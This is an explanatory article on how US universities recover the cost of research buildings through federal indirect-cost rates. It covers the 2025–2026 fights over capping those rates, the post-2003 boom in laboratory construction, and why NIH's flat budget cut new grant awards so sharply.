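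Under those rules a university can count depreciation, which spreads the cost of a building over the years it is expected to last. A $100 million building expected to last 40 years depreciates by $2.5 million a year. The university must leave out the price of the land and anything the federal government paid toward construction. It can include parts of the building that private donors paid for, unless a law or agreement forbids it. It can also count running costs such as heating, cleaning, repairs and security.

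The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes the rules on what federal grants may pay for, and for decades it refused to accept interest as a cost. OMB's *Cost Principles for Non-Profit Organizations* (1994) gives the history. On August 3, 1982, OMB changed the rule to let universities charge interest on buildings they acquired or completed on or after July 1 of that year. The loan must come from an independent lender, and interest on refinancing older debts does not count. The building's total cost also can't exceed the rent for a comparable one nearby.

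In 1994 OMB proposed to extend the repayment of interest to other nonprofit organizations, but on stricter terms. An organization would have to show that it needed a building for federal work if the government expected to repay 51 percent or more of the cost. If the building cost over $10 million, the organization would need federal approval in advance. OMB reasoned that universities didn't need these tests because they generally paid most of the cost of their buildings and so had reason to be economical. That may be true of a campus as a whole, but it is doubtful for a medical research building filled with NIH-funded work. OMB later added some checks for universities. From 1996 they had to compare buying with leasing for any building over $500,000, and from 1998 the government reviewed whether the costs of large research facilities were reasonable.

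### From building costs to a percentage

The rate covers two kinds of shared cost, facilities and administration:

**Indirect rate = (facilities costs of research + administrative costs of research) ÷ direct-cost base**

Facilities costs include depreciation, interest, building operations and libraries. Most universities also teach students, and some treat patients, so they have to work out how much of each building is used for research. Many send staff from room to room to record what people do there. A laboratory used only for research counts entirely as research space. If a room has several uses, the university divides the space according to the salaries or working time of the people who use it. If research accounts for 80 percent of the space in a building, 80 percent of the building's depreciation, interest and running costs count as research costs.

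A university gains by classifying more of its rooms as research space, and HHS told its negotiators to check for this. They were to interview the people who used a sample of rooms and to be suspicious of departments with a lot of research space but few research salaries. Space under construction did not count until the building was finished and in use.

The direct-cost base consists of research salaries, benefits, supplies, services and travel, plus the first $25,000 of each subcontract. It excludes major equipment, tuition and a few other items. Because the base also includes research that the university pays for itself, part of each building's cost is assigned to that research, and no outside funder repays that part.

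Administrative costs can add at most 26 percentage points to a university's indirect cost rate. OMB imposed this cap in October 1991, during the dispute over Stanford's charges, which had included depreciation on a yacht. Stanford's rate fell from 70 to 55.5 percent. Facilities costs have no cap, so a university at the administrative limit could raise its rate only by spending more on buildings and their upkeep. HHS watched for universities that reclassified administrative expenses as facilities costs.

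### A $100 million building

Suppose a university borrows the full $100 million for a laboratory building at 5 percent interest and repays it in 30 equal yearly payments. Its debt service, the yearly payment of interest and principal, is

**$100 million × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻³⁰) = $6.5 million**

In the first year, $5 million of the university's $6.5 million loan payment is interest. The government bases its contribution on interest and depreciation, which together come to $7.5 million, rather than on the loan payment. If federal grants account for 70 percent of the building's use, the government repays $5.25 million and the university must find about $1.3 million elsewhere. If they account for 35 percent, the government repays about $2.6 million and the university must find about $3.9 million, three times as much.

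The interest shrinks as the university pays off the loan, so the government's contribution falls over time even if the building stays full (all figures in $ million):

| Year | Interest | Depreciation | Repaid at 70% federal use | Repaid at 35% federal use | Loan payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.25 | 2.63 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 2.50 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 6.51 |
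| 30 | 0.31 | 2.50 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 6.51 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0 |

If 70 percent of a building's use is for federally funded research, the government covers 81 percent of the loan payment in the first year but only 30 percent in the last. Over the full 40 years, it repays $137 million, or 70 percent, of the $195 million cost of the building and interest. A university that judged the project by its first year would underestimate its own share of the cost.

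The rules also favor borrowing over paying in cash. If the university had paid the $100 million from its reserves, it would have lost the investment income on that money, and the government would have repaid none of the loss. At 70 percent use, it would have received $1.75 million a year for depreciation. With a loan, it receives that plus $3.5 million toward the first year's interest, and its reserves stay invested. Ehrenberg and Milton say universities borrow partly because the endowment may earn more than the loan costs and because grants may repay part of the interest on a research building.

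The example leaves out the cost of running the building, any interest during construction, and any money the university contributes. It also assumes that the whole building lasts 40 years, but HHS let universities use shorter lives for elevators, ventilation and built-in laboratory equipment than for the shell. If half of the $100 million went on such items and they lasted 20 years, yearly depreciation would be $3.75 million, and the first-year repayment at 70 percent use would be $6.1 million, nearly the whole loan payment. The university would have to replace those items after 20 years, with ten years left on the loan.

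### How rate negotiations delay or change the repayment

A university puts the cost of a building into a single rate for all research on campus and recovers it from whatever grants it holds, rather than billing the government for a share of the building. In the example, research could occupy 80 percent of the building, so that $6 million of the $7.5 million goes into the rate. If federal grants that pay the full rate make up $175 million of the campus's $200 million direct-cost base, they cover $5.25 million, or 70 percent of the $7.5 million.

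| Research costs in the rate | Amount | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Older buildings, building operations and libraries | $48 million | 24 |
| Depreciation and interest on the new building | $6 million | 3 |
| Administration ($60 million, counted up to the cap) | $52 million | 26 |
| **Total** | **$106 million** | **53** |

The new building adds three percentage points, and 3 percent of $175 million is $5.25 million. The money comes from grants across campus, including those of scientists who work in old laboratories.

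The extra income from a higher overhead rate may take years to arrive in full. The government calculates rates from a past year's costs and prefers to set them for several years at a time. HHS did accept forecasts of depreciation and interest if a university could document that a major building was about to open, but it refused forecasts of running costs. Since 1996, each award has also kept its starting rate until the scientist competes for a renewal. If all awards last four years and a quarter of them end each year, three extra percentage points bring in about $1.3 million in the first year, $2.6 million in the second, and $5.25 million only in the fourth, while the lenders expect $6.5 million from the start.

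With a fixed rate, losing grants also reduces income immediately. If the university's federal base fell by half, to $87.5 million, the same three points would bring in $2.6 million, which is the 35 percent case above.

The university's recovery after the next negotiation depends on how it has used the space. Its base is now $112.5 million, including the $25 million of other research. If the remaining scientists still occupy all the laboratories, the $6 million is 5.3 percent of the smaller base, and the university recovers $4.7 million. The rate has risen because fewer grants share the same building. But if research has shrunk to 45 percent of the building's space, in line with the fall in the base, the building again adds three points to the rate and the recovery stays at $2.6 million. HHS normally let universities charge for idle space for at most a year, and only if they had needed the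 space when they acquired it and could not have foreseen the change. A university might also keep scientists working at its own expense. Their laboratories would still count as research space, but their spending would count in the base, and nobody would reimburse the university for the building costs assigned to that spending.

The Boston Biomedical Research Institute, an independent nonprofit that relied on NIH, closed in 2013 despite a high indirect-cost rate. Its scientists had won fewer grants as the agency's budget tightened, and its running costs fell more slowly than its grant income. By 2012 its negotiated rate had risen to 103 percent, the highest among the more than 600 institutions in Ledford's data, but it recovered only $2.4 million on $3.4 million of direct costs, or about 70 percent. The institute was an extreme case because it had no tuition income, research took up its whole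 building, and the cap on administration did not apply to it.

Most institutions receive much less than their negotiated rate for indirect costs. Ledford found that negotiated rates averaged 53 percent, while the rates institutions actually received averaged 34 percent. The gap arises because the negotiated rate does not apply to every expense and NIH pays less on some grants, such as 8 percent on certain awards for young scientists. NIH officials said in 2014 that the share of the agency's budget going to indirect costs had held steady for more than two decades. One university could raise its share of these payments by building, but the total for all universities grew with the NIH budget and stopped growing when the budget did.

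### The university as a shopping mall

Stephan's comparison of universities to shopping malls explains why they kept building. A university with more laboratories can house more scientists who bring in grants, just as a mall with more floor space can take in more shops. Stephan writes that some universities without enough money for new buildings sold bonds, assuming that better facilities would attract more research-active faculty, whose grants would repay the debt. Scientists on soft money are most like shopkeepers, because they pay for their place at the university out of their grants.

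In AAUP's *The Crisis in Extramural Funding*, the climate scientist Joel Norris describes how some universities set up research centers expecting grants to pay all of the salaries and the indirect-cost payments from those grants to repay the cost of the building. Norris writes that such projects "do not always pay off and frequently require bailouts," but does not say how many there were.

Comparing the university to a shop's landlord is less useful for working out who bears the risk. A shop pays rent on its floor space, usually under a lease of several years. A scientist pays a percentage of direct spending, so someone with a large grant and a small room pays more than someone with a small grant and a large room. Scientists sign no lease, and the payments stop when a grant ends. The university may then be unable to reclaim the laboratory from the scientist, who has tenure, and may even owe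 the scientist a salary.

A university with empty laboratories has fewer options than a mall owner with empty units, who can lower the rent or let them to a gym. The university's bonds may prevent it from renting the space to a biotechnology start-up, and rooms converted to teaching no longer count as research space. The overhead charge on its remaining grants may even go up. The university also can't profit from the space when grants are plentiful, because it can claim only its costs, with administration capped at 26 percentage points of the overhead rate. It hopes to gain mostly scientific standing and a larger faculty, which do not help with the loan payments.

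Norris also writes that the government doesn't restrict how universities spend the indirect money. This is mostly true, but since 1991 the 99 largest recipients of federal research funds have had to use the part that covers depreciation for research facilities, or reserve it for them, within five years. The rule directs some of the money to buildings but doesn't replace it when a university's grants end.

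### The attempt to set a 15 percent rate

The 15 percent cap on indirect cost rates that NIH announced in February 2025 would have applied to both existing and new grants. Any university may already claim 15 percent without negotiating a rate, according to *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026). The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense soon announced similar limits.

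NIH argued that too much of its money went to overhead, and said that indirect costs had taken $9 billion of the $35 billion it awarded in the previous year. At 15 percent of the other $26 billion, indirect costs would have been at most $3.9 billion.

The university in the example recovers $92.8 million a year on its federal grants at a rate of 53 percent. If every agency paid 15 percent, it would recover $26.3 million, which is less than its administration alone costs. If it divided that among its expenses in the same proportions as before, about $1.5 million would go toward the new building, which has a loan payment of $6.5 million. A rate cut removes the money that pays for space but leaves all the research in place, whereas a fall in grants eventually lets a university close laboratories and save on staff and supplies.

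In *Universities Do Spend Indirect Costs on Research, And It's Still Not Enough*, Irizarry (2025) responded to the announcement by estimating the costs of a department of 20 biomedical researchers who bring in $10 million a year in direct costs. They would need about 20,000 square feet of laboratory space, which would cost $25 million to $75 million to build. Irizarry put the yearly cost of space at $3 million and all indirect costs at $8 million. An indirect cost rate of 50 percent would bring in $5 million, while a 15 percent rate would bring in $1.5 million, half the cost of the space. Irizarry based these round numbers on experience of budget meetings, not on a real department's accounts. The figure for space is plausible, since on the terms of the loan above, the building would cost between $1.6 million and $4.9 million a year before heating or repairs.

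Noll and Rogerson make a respectable case for flat rates in *The Economics of University Indirect Cost Reimbursement in Federal Research Grants*. They argue that both the government and universities would be better off with fixed rates that did not depend on each university's actual costs. A university could not then raise its rate by putting up another building, and it would avoid much of the work of room surveys and negotiations. But their argument is about the rules under which a university decides to build, whereas NIH's cap would also have applied to universities that had already borrowed under rules that committed the government to repaying part of their interest. The cap would have weakened those universities' operating results without reducing their debts, and credit rating agencies consider both.

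The cap never took effect. Since 2018, a clause in NIH's appropriations has required the agency to keep paying indirect costs under the existing rules, and the courts that ruled against the cap found that NIH had violated this clause. Courts also blocked the limits at the other agencies. Congress kept the existing system in its funding laws for 2026, but in April of that year the administration proposed to continue the 15 percent cap at NIH.

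In May 2026 OMB proposed a broad revision of the rules for federal grants. It would leave negotiated indirect rates unchanged but stop universities from counting certain expenses, such as journal subscriptions, unless an agency approved them first. When applications were otherwise equal, agencies would have to favor institutions with lower indirect rates. A university whose costly new building raised its rate would then be at a disadvantage in competing for the grants it needed to pay for the building. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations representing research universities, warned that disallowing the expenses would leave less money for research infrastructure, including facilities.

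OMB received at least 164,000 comments on the proposal. In September, Congress barred OMB from finalizing the rule before mid-December (Knott 2026, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*). More than 100 organizations complained to Congress in November that other agencies were trying to adopt similar rules in the meantime. In early December 2026, universities were still recovering building costs through their negotiated rates.

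## How much laboratory space was built, and on what forecasts

Between 1998 and 2011, US universities increased their research space for biology and medicine by about 60 percent. They added more than half of the new space after 2003, when NIH's budget had stopped growing in real terms. In a 2006 survey, medical schools expected their NIH grants to grow by 30 percent over five years, but NIH's budget grew by 9 percent over that period.

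### The national surveys of research space

The National Science Foundation has surveyed universities' research buildings every two years since 1986, when Congress was concerned about their condition. The survey covers every university and college that spent at least $1 million on research and development in the previous fiscal year. The 2003 edition covered 465 institutions and the 2023 edition covered 602. Some joined because inflation and growth raised their spending above $1 million, but they probably add little to the total space. Institutions that award no doctorates, which tend to be smaller, held only 4 percent of the space in 2005.

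Research space is floor area assigned to research, measured in net assignable square feet. It includes laboratories, equipment rooms, animal housing and the part of each office used for research, whether the university owns or leases the building. Some universities record only a room's main use instead of dividing the area of shared rooms among their uses, so the totals are partly estimates.

The figures below are in millions of square feet. Those through 2005 come from the National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Research Facilities* (2007), and later ones come from the newest edition (2024), published by the foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

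| Fiscal year | All research space | Biological and medical |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 112 | 43.2 |
| 1992 | 122 | 50.4 |
| 1996 | 136 | 54.5 |
| 1998 | 143 | 56.2 |
| 1999 | 148 | 57.9 |
| 2001 | 155 | 61.2 |
| 2003 | 172.7 | 70.9 |
| 2005 | 185.1 | 78.2 |
| 2007 | 187.9 | 81.8 |
| 2009 | 196.1 | 86.6 |
| 2011 | 202.2 | 90.4 |
| 2015 | 214.5 | 95.1 |
| 2019 | 226.9 | 99.4 |
| 2023 | 240.2 | 101.2 |

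The last column adds two fields, which the survey called biological sciences and medical sciences until 2005. In 2007 the foundation renamed them and moved many disciplines between fields. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (2024) advises against comparing single fields across that year. Biological space rose by 6.3 million square feet between the 2005 and 2007 surveys while medical space fell by 2.7 million, probably in part because disciplines moved from one to the other. Adding the two fields cancels those moves but not moves to or from other fields, so their combined growth across 2007 is approximate.

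Total research space grew by 11 percent from 2001 to 2003, the largest two-year increase since 1988, according to the National Science Foundation's *Universities Continue to Expand Their Research Space with the Largest Increase*. Earlier two-year increases had ranged from about 4 to 7 percent. Inside Higher Ed linked the jump to the NIH doubling, noting that medical sciences gained 7.1 million of the 17.5 million square feet added and biological sciences gained 2.6 million. The other 45 percent went to fields that depend much less on NIH, including engineering, computer science and the social sciences.

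Part of the jump may also come from a change in the survey. The 2001 survey had only two questions, and the foundation extensively redesigned it for 2003, although it tried to keep the results comparable. Medical space grew by a quarter between 2001 and 2003, yet the medical buildings that universities had started in 1998 and 1999 cost only about $900 million. Buildings started in 2000 and 2001 could account for the rest, but the survey did not cover construction in those years.

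Until at least 2005, the survey also covered independent hospitals and nonprofit institutes that received $1 million or more from NIH. Their biological and medical space shrank slightly, from 19.1 million square feet in 1999 to 18.1 million in 2005, while universities' grew by 35 percent. The institutions covered may have changed between editions, but the doubling evidently did not lead every institution that depended on NIH grants to build.

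### Three growth figures that seem to conflict

Stephan's history gives two figures for the building boom, and others cite a third. All three agree with the survey tables when each is matched to the type of space and the years it covers.

| Figure | Closest match in the surveys | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One-third, 2001 to 2006 | Biological and medical space, 2001–2007 | 34% |
| 30 percent, 2001 to 2011 | All research space, 2001–2011 | 30% |
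| 50 percent in a decade | Biological and medical space, 1999–2009 | 50% |
| | Biological and medical space, 2001–2011 | 48% |

There was no survey in 2006. Stephan describes 2001 to 2006 as a six-year period, which suggests that the one-third figure runs to the 2007 survey. Growth to 2005 was 28 percent. The 30 percent figure is the most reliable of the three because totals do not depend on how the foundation sorted disciplines into fields.

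Biological and medical laboratory space grew by 26 percent during the doubling, from 1998 to 2003, and by another 28 percent from 2003 to 2011.

### What universities started, and who paid

Construction was fairly flat before the doubling. In 1996 the National Science Foundation reported that universities were spending money to shore up existing facilities. Inflation-adjusted federal support for construction had fallen from $541 million in 1990–91 to $207 million in 1994–95.

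The next table shows how much research space universities started to build in selected two-year periods, and what it cost, not adjusted for inflation. Costs by field for the earlier years come from the National Science Foundation's *Costs for new construction of S&E research space in academic institutions* (2008). Those from 2006 onward come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Costs for new construction of science and engineering research space*.

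| Fiscal years | Space started (million sq ft) | Cost ($ billion) | Biological and medical ($ billion) | Institutions and other sources | State and local | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | – | 2.1 | 1.0 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 1990–91 | – | 3.0 | 1.6 | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| 1994–95 | – | 2.8 | 1.3 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| 1998–99 | – | 2.8 | 1.7 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| 2000–01 | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | – | – | – |
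| 2002–03 | 16 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 2004–05 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 2006–07 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 2008–09 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 61% | 37% | 3% |
| 2010–11 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 2016–17 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 2022–23 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 79% | 19% | 1% |

The total costs come from the survey's tables on funding sources. The tables by field give slightly different totals for 1998–99 ($3.2 billion) and 2004–05 ($6.1 billion). From 2002 the survey raised its cutoff for leaving out small projects from $100,000 to $250,000 for a single field, so the later totals are slightly too low compared with the earlier ones.

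In 2002 and 2003, 216 universities started 420 projects. The foundation first put their cost at $7.6 billion and later revised it to $7.4 billion, more than two and a half times the 1998–99 figure. The survey did not cover 2000 and 2001, so it is unclear how early in the doubling the boom began.

Universities told the National Science Foundation that they planned to start building another 19 million square feet in 2004 and 2005, at a cost of $9.1 billion. They started 10.2 million, or 54 percent, according to the foundation's *New construction of S&E research space in academic institutions* (2008). Universities always start less than they plan, so the shortfall does not show that they cut back when the doubling ended. *Science and Engineering Research Space at Academic Institutions* (Gibbons 2024) lists the plans for each two-year period since 2008. Universities started between 40 and 79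 percent of the space planned for those periods.

The projects that universities did start cost about $590 per square foot, compared with the roughly $480 implied by their plans for 2004–05. Spending therefore fell short of the plans by much less than the amount of new space did. By 2022–23, the cost had reached about $1,320 per square foot.

State government funding also fell, from $2.4 billion for projects started in 2002–03 to $1.3 billion for those started in 2004–05, while funding from universities and other sources fell only from $4.7 billion to $4.2 billion. Private universities had never received much from the states. At those that award doctorates, institutional and other funds covered 92 percent of the cost in 2002–03, compared with 53 percent at public ones, according to the National Science Board's *Source of funds for new construction of S&E research space* (2018).

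The survey groups gifts, endowments, operating income, recovered indirect costs and borrowing under "institutional funds and other sources", so it cannot show how much of the building universities paid for with debt.

Some of the construction replaced old laboratories. In 2005, universities judged that 17 percent of their research space needed renovation and another 5 percent needed replacement. A university could have had good reason to build even if it expected no growth in its grants.

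### From decision to opening

Universities started construction on about $4.2 billion of biological and medical buildings in 2002–03 and on nearly $16 billion more from 2004 through 2011. The Daily Pennsylvanian, the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper, reported that medical schools' building boom began with the doubling but that most schools started construction only after 2003.

Much of the lag is the time it takes to plan and build a laboratory. A university has to decide what it needs, hire architects, find donors, arrange loans and obtain permits before construction can start. The following timetable is hypothetical, but the budget changes in it are real.

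| Year | Stage of the project | Change in NIH budget that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | University decides to build | +14.7% |
| 2002 | Design and fundraising | +14.0% |
| 2003 | Final approval and borrowing | +16.5% |
| 2004 | Construction starts | +3.2% |
| 2006 | Building opens and new faculty arrive | −0.1% |
| 2009 | Their start-up money runs out | +3.2% |

Up to the final approval, each year's budget news would have encouraged this university to go ahead. By 2004 it would have paid for the design, sold bonds and accepted gifts for a particular building. Canceling at that point would still be possible, but would leave it with debts, disappointed donors and no laboratories. The scientists hired for the building would need their first large grants five or six years after the final approval.

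Universities had to guess what the budget would be after the doubling. Hur and colleagues point out that the yearly research budget has always been hard to predict, partly because Congress and the administration make last-minute changes to balance the budget as a whole.

### What medical schools expected

In a 2006 AAMC survey, 84 medical schools planned to increase their research space by 26 percent and expected their NIH grants to grow by 30 percent from 2003 to 2008, or about 5.4 percent a year. Howard Dickler, the AAMC's director for clinical research, told The Daily Pennsylvanian, "It's a disconnect." NIH's budget had grown by only 5 percent in the three years to 2006.

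The schools' 30 percent forecast amounted to real growth of only about 6 percent over five years, because the biomedical price index rose by about 22 percent from 2003 to 2008. Most of their error came from assuming that NIH's budget would at least keep up with research prices.

The schools also overestimated how much they would build, or at least how soon. All US medical schools had 40.1 million square feet of research space in 2005, so a 26 percent increase would have brought them to 50.5 million. They had 47.6 million in 2011 and did not pass 50.5 million until between 2019 and 2021. The 84 schools may have built faster than the rest, but the gap fits the general pattern of construction falling behind plans.

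According to AAMC figures, average debt service on buildings was $3.5 million per school in 2003. Stephan writes that it "grew to $6.9 million in 2008," citing Heinig, Krakower and colleagues (2007). *Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery*, the article cited, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2007, so the 2008 figure must have been a projection, not a record of what schools paid. It does show that schools expected their payments to nearly double in five years. On the terms of the loan in the previous section, 5 percent over 30 years, another $3.4 million a year would repay about $52 million of borrowing.

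### The University of Pennsylvania's research tower

The University of Pennsylvania was building a $370 million biomedical research tower, which it planned to complete in 2010. Glen Gaulton, executive vice dean of its medical school, told The Daily Pennsylvanian that he expected NIH funding to return to growth of 3 to 5 percent a year.

American Medical News (2007) reported that research prices had risen by an average of 4 percent a year since 2004. Gaulton was therefore predicting that NIH's budget would roughly keep up with research prices, to within a percentage point. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology was asking Congress for more, 6.7 percent a year from 2008 to 2010, to put NIH back on track. But NIH's budget grew by no more than 2.2 percent in any year from 2005 to 2008, which was below even Gaulton's forecast. In 2009 it grew by 3.2 percent, near the bottom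 of his range and still below the rise in research prices.

Dickler and other experts thought the forecast might be a little unrealistic. Kei Koizumi, who followed research budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, described "a long-term shift toward fewer dollars available for biomedical research."

If NIH funding failed to recover, Gaulton said, Penn might delay completing the laboratories and other facilities on two floors. Leaving floors unfinished postpones the cost of fume hoods, benches, ventilation and start-up packages for the scientists who would work there, but it does not recover money already spent on the foundations and outer walls.

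### Why the plans could not all succeed

If a medical school expanded its research space by 26 percent between 2003 and 2008 and kept the same share of the NIH budget, its NIH grants would have grown by about 9 percent, as the budget did.

| | The 30 percent forecast comes true | The school keeps its 2003 share |
|---|---|---|
| NIH grants in 2008 | $130 million | $109 million |
| The same in 2003 research prices | $106 million | $89 million |
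| Real grant money per square foot, compared with 2003 | −16% | −29% |

To reach $130 million, the school needs $21 million a year more than its old share would bring, which is less than 0.1% of NIH's budget. A dean could reasonably hope to win that much with a new building and a few dozen well-chosen recruits, some of whom would bring grants. The school's trustees and lenders could compare the plan with the school's past success and find nothing wrong with it.

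But the extra $21 million has to come from other institutions. A scientist who moves to the new building with a grant leaves an empty laboratory somewhere else, and a new grant for the school generally means a rejection for another applicant. The forecasts of the 84 schools in the AAMC survey could have been right as a group only if the schools' share of NIH's money had risen by about a fifth. If every institution that NIH supports had planned on 30 percent growth, and NIH had kept dividing its budget as before, the agency would have needed $35.4 billion in 2008 to meet those plans, but it received $29.6 billion.

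Shirley Tilghman, then president of Princeton, later made the same point about universities that hoped to pay for their buildings by winning more grants than their rivals. Stephan quotes her as saying that "this just can't be true for every academic medical center."

A school could have learned that the schools' combined plans were unrealistic only by adding them up, and it had little reason to do so. Schools competed for scientists and donors, and one that held back alone would have given up grants without making the national total any more realistic. The AAMC survey brought many of the plans together only in 2006, three years after the doubling ended.

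Lower-ranked schools also faced more of the risk. Stephan notes that the very top institutions have kept their share of NIH funding, so lower-ranked schools absorb most of the shortfall. The experts who doubted Gaulton's forecast expected Penn's standing to protect it from serious damage, and were more worried about less prominent medical schools that had built laboratories expecting to win the same grants.

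## Why a flat budget cut new grants so sharply

From 2003 to 2006 NIH's yearly budget grew by 5 percent, yet the agency made 20 percent fewer R01 awards for new projects. It had promised most of its money to grants from earlier years, so the slowdown in budget growth affected new grants almost exclusively. Applications kept rising, and the success rate dropped by about a third.

### Four-year grants in a budget that stops growing

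NIH pays for most grants one year at a time, so each new award commits part of the next few budgets. The agency has "no legal obligation" to make the later payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. But Berg, who directed one of NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, reports in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* that NIH makes 98 to 99 percent of these payments.

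If every grant lasts four years and costs the same each year, a simple rule gives the money available for new ones:

**Money for new grants = yearly payments on the grants that have just ended + change in the budget**

Suppose an agency's budget grows by 15 percent a year, reaches $100 million and then stays there. In the last year of growth, new grants take $30.5 million. Grants that began one, two and three years earlier take $26.5 million, $23.0 million and $20.0 million. The following years look like this (in $ million):

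| Year | Owed to existing grants | Left for new grants | Compared with last year of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 69.5 | 30.5 | – |
| Flat year 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | −34% |
| Flat year 2 | 77.0 | 23.0 | −24% |
| Flat year 3 | 73.5 | 26.5 | −13% |
| Flat year 4 | 69.5 | 30.5 | 0% |
| Flat year 5 | 80.0 | 20.0 | −34% |

In the first flat year, only the oldest and smallest group of grants ends, which frees $20.0 million for new grants. Another 15 percent increase would have raised that to $35.0 million. The entire $15 million difference comes out of new grants, and scientists who already hold grants see no change until theirs run out.

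Money for new grants recovers in the fourth year, when the large group of grants from the last year of growth ends. It falls again in the fifth, when the small group from the first flat year ends. If every grant lasted exactly four years, this cycle would repeat forever. Real grants vary in length, so the groups overlap and the amount available each year moves toward the average of $25 million. That is still 18 percent below the $30.5 million of the last year of growth, so part of the drop is permanent.

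The size of the first drop depends on how fast the budget had been growing. A budget that doubles over ten years grows by about 7.2 percent a year. If it then went flat, money for new grants would fall by 19 percent instead of 34. Inflation makes the drop worse. If each new grant cost 4 percent more than the year before, the number of new grants in the example would fall by 37 percent in the first flat year.

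### What NIH's own figures show

Freeman and Van Reenen list R01 applications and awards separately for scientists who had held NIH grants before and those who had not. Adding the two groups gives these totals, which include a few equivalent types of grant:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 30.9% |
| 1999 | 22,135 | 7,111 | 32.1% |
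| 2002 | 22,272 | 6,834 | 30.7% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30.2% |
| 2004 | 27,654 | 7,035 | 25.4% |
| 2005 | 28,540 | 6,489 | 22.7% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 20.7% |

Awards for new projects and competitive renewals of existing ones together fell by 19 percent in three years. The two economists' figure of 20 percent covers only new projects, for which awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612. Renewals fell by 16 percent, from 2,858 to 2,388. But the total number of research grants NIH was funding, old and new, rose slightly, from 46,081 to 46,797.

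The decline was slower than in the example, at only 6 percent in 2004. NIH's budget was still growing a little. In the example, 3 percent growth in the first year after the boom would have reduced the fall from 34 to 24 percent. R01s had also never grown by 15 percent a year. After a jump in 1999, the number of awards slipped until 2002, even though the budget was rising by about 14 percent a year. Berg writes that from the middle of the doubling many institutes started large team projects, often costing several million dollars each. These kept success rates from rising far above their usual level, a rise that Berg suggests might have seemed politically problematic.

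After 2003, the number of R01 awards tracked the number of expiring grants fairly closely. NIH made 7,035 awards in 2004, compared with 7,108 four years earlier, and 6,061 in 2006, compared with 6,834 in 2002. With almost no budget growth, NIH could fund roughly as many grants as had ended, less the number lost to rising costs. Tham also found, in *Booms and Busts in NIH Funding*, that R01 funding for new projects fluctuates more than total R01 funding.

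Zerhouni, NIH's director at the time, gave the same explanation for the shortage in 2006. He wrote that ongoing projects took over 80 percent of the budget, and that money for new grants came only from projects that had started four or five years earlier and were now ending, and from any budget increase. NIH cut its payments on existing awards by 2.35 percent that year to free some money. In the first flat year of the example, a cut of that size would save $1.9 million of the $80 million owed and raise the money for new grants by 9 percent.

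Zerhouni expected some relief as the larger groups of grants awarded from 2003 to 2005 ended. Awards for new R01 projects rose by 10 percent in 2007, to 3,961. Some of the money came from further cuts to existing projects, so expiring grants explain only part of the increase.

### Hiring depends on growth

Freeman and Van Reenen use the accelerator model to explain the effect on scientists. Economists developed the model to explain why business investment swings more widely than sales. A company whose sales are growing buys machines to replace old ones and to expand. When sales level off, it needs only replacements, so its orders for machines fall even though its sales have not. In Freeman and Van Reenen's version, described in Issues in Science and Technology, federal research spending takes the place of sales and newly hired researchers take the place of machines.

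The model has one equation:

**Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁**

Suppose laboratories employ 1,000 scientists, 5 percent leave each year, and funding grows enough to support 10 percent more. The laboratories hire 50 people as replacements and 100 for the new posts. If funding then stays level, they need to replace only 55 of their 1,100 scientists the next year, and hiring falls by 63 percent. To hire 150 people again, they would need funding to grow by another 8.6 percent.

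Universities that trained more scientists because laboratories were hiring 150 a year would therefore have too many applicants as soon as growth stopped. Freeman and Van Reenen report that during the doubling, the number of biology postdocs rose by 18 percent and senior life science faculty by 13 percent, and that neither grew afterward. These figures fit the direction of the effect the model predicts but are a weak test of its size, because Freeman and Van Reenen illustrate the model with a stylized diagram and do not fit it to NIH's data.

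### The cost of growing quickly

The two economists add that expansion is more expensive the faster it happens. A university that opens one laboratory has to recruit staff and order equipment, which disrupts its other work for a while. If it opens five at once, they compete for the same technicians and builders, and the disruption may be more than five times as great.

Economists commonly assume that these adjustment costs rise with the square of the change. Opening ten laboratories in one year would then cause 100 units of disruption, while opening two a year for five years would cause 4 units a year, or 20 in all. On the same assumption, doubling NIH's budget in ten equal steps instead of five would have halved the adjustment costs. The drop in new grants when the doubling ended would also have been much smaller.

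Freeman and Van Reenen cite studies that found higher adjustment costs for research than for other kinds of investment, but they give no estimate for NIH. They acknowledge that one large increase may be cheaper than several small ones if most of the cost is fixed and cannot be recovered. They doubt that this describes research spending as a whole, but it describes a laboratory building fairly well, because a university cannot put up a small part of one each year. The argument for gradual growth is therefore stronger for hiring than for any single building, though a slower rise in the national budget might still have led universities to start their buildings in different years.

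Slower growth also has a disadvantage, because research that starts later produces results later. The two economists leave most of this out of their comparison because they argue that the benefits of earlier research must eventually diminish, while the harm from growing too fast keeps increasing.

### Why applications kept rising

NIH received 24,151 applications for research project grants in 1998 and expected more than 46,000 in 2006, according to Zerhouni. The number of scientists applying rose from about 19,000 to 34,000. If applicants had still submitted the 1998 average number of applications each, the total would have reached about 43,000, so growth in the number of applicants accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the increase.

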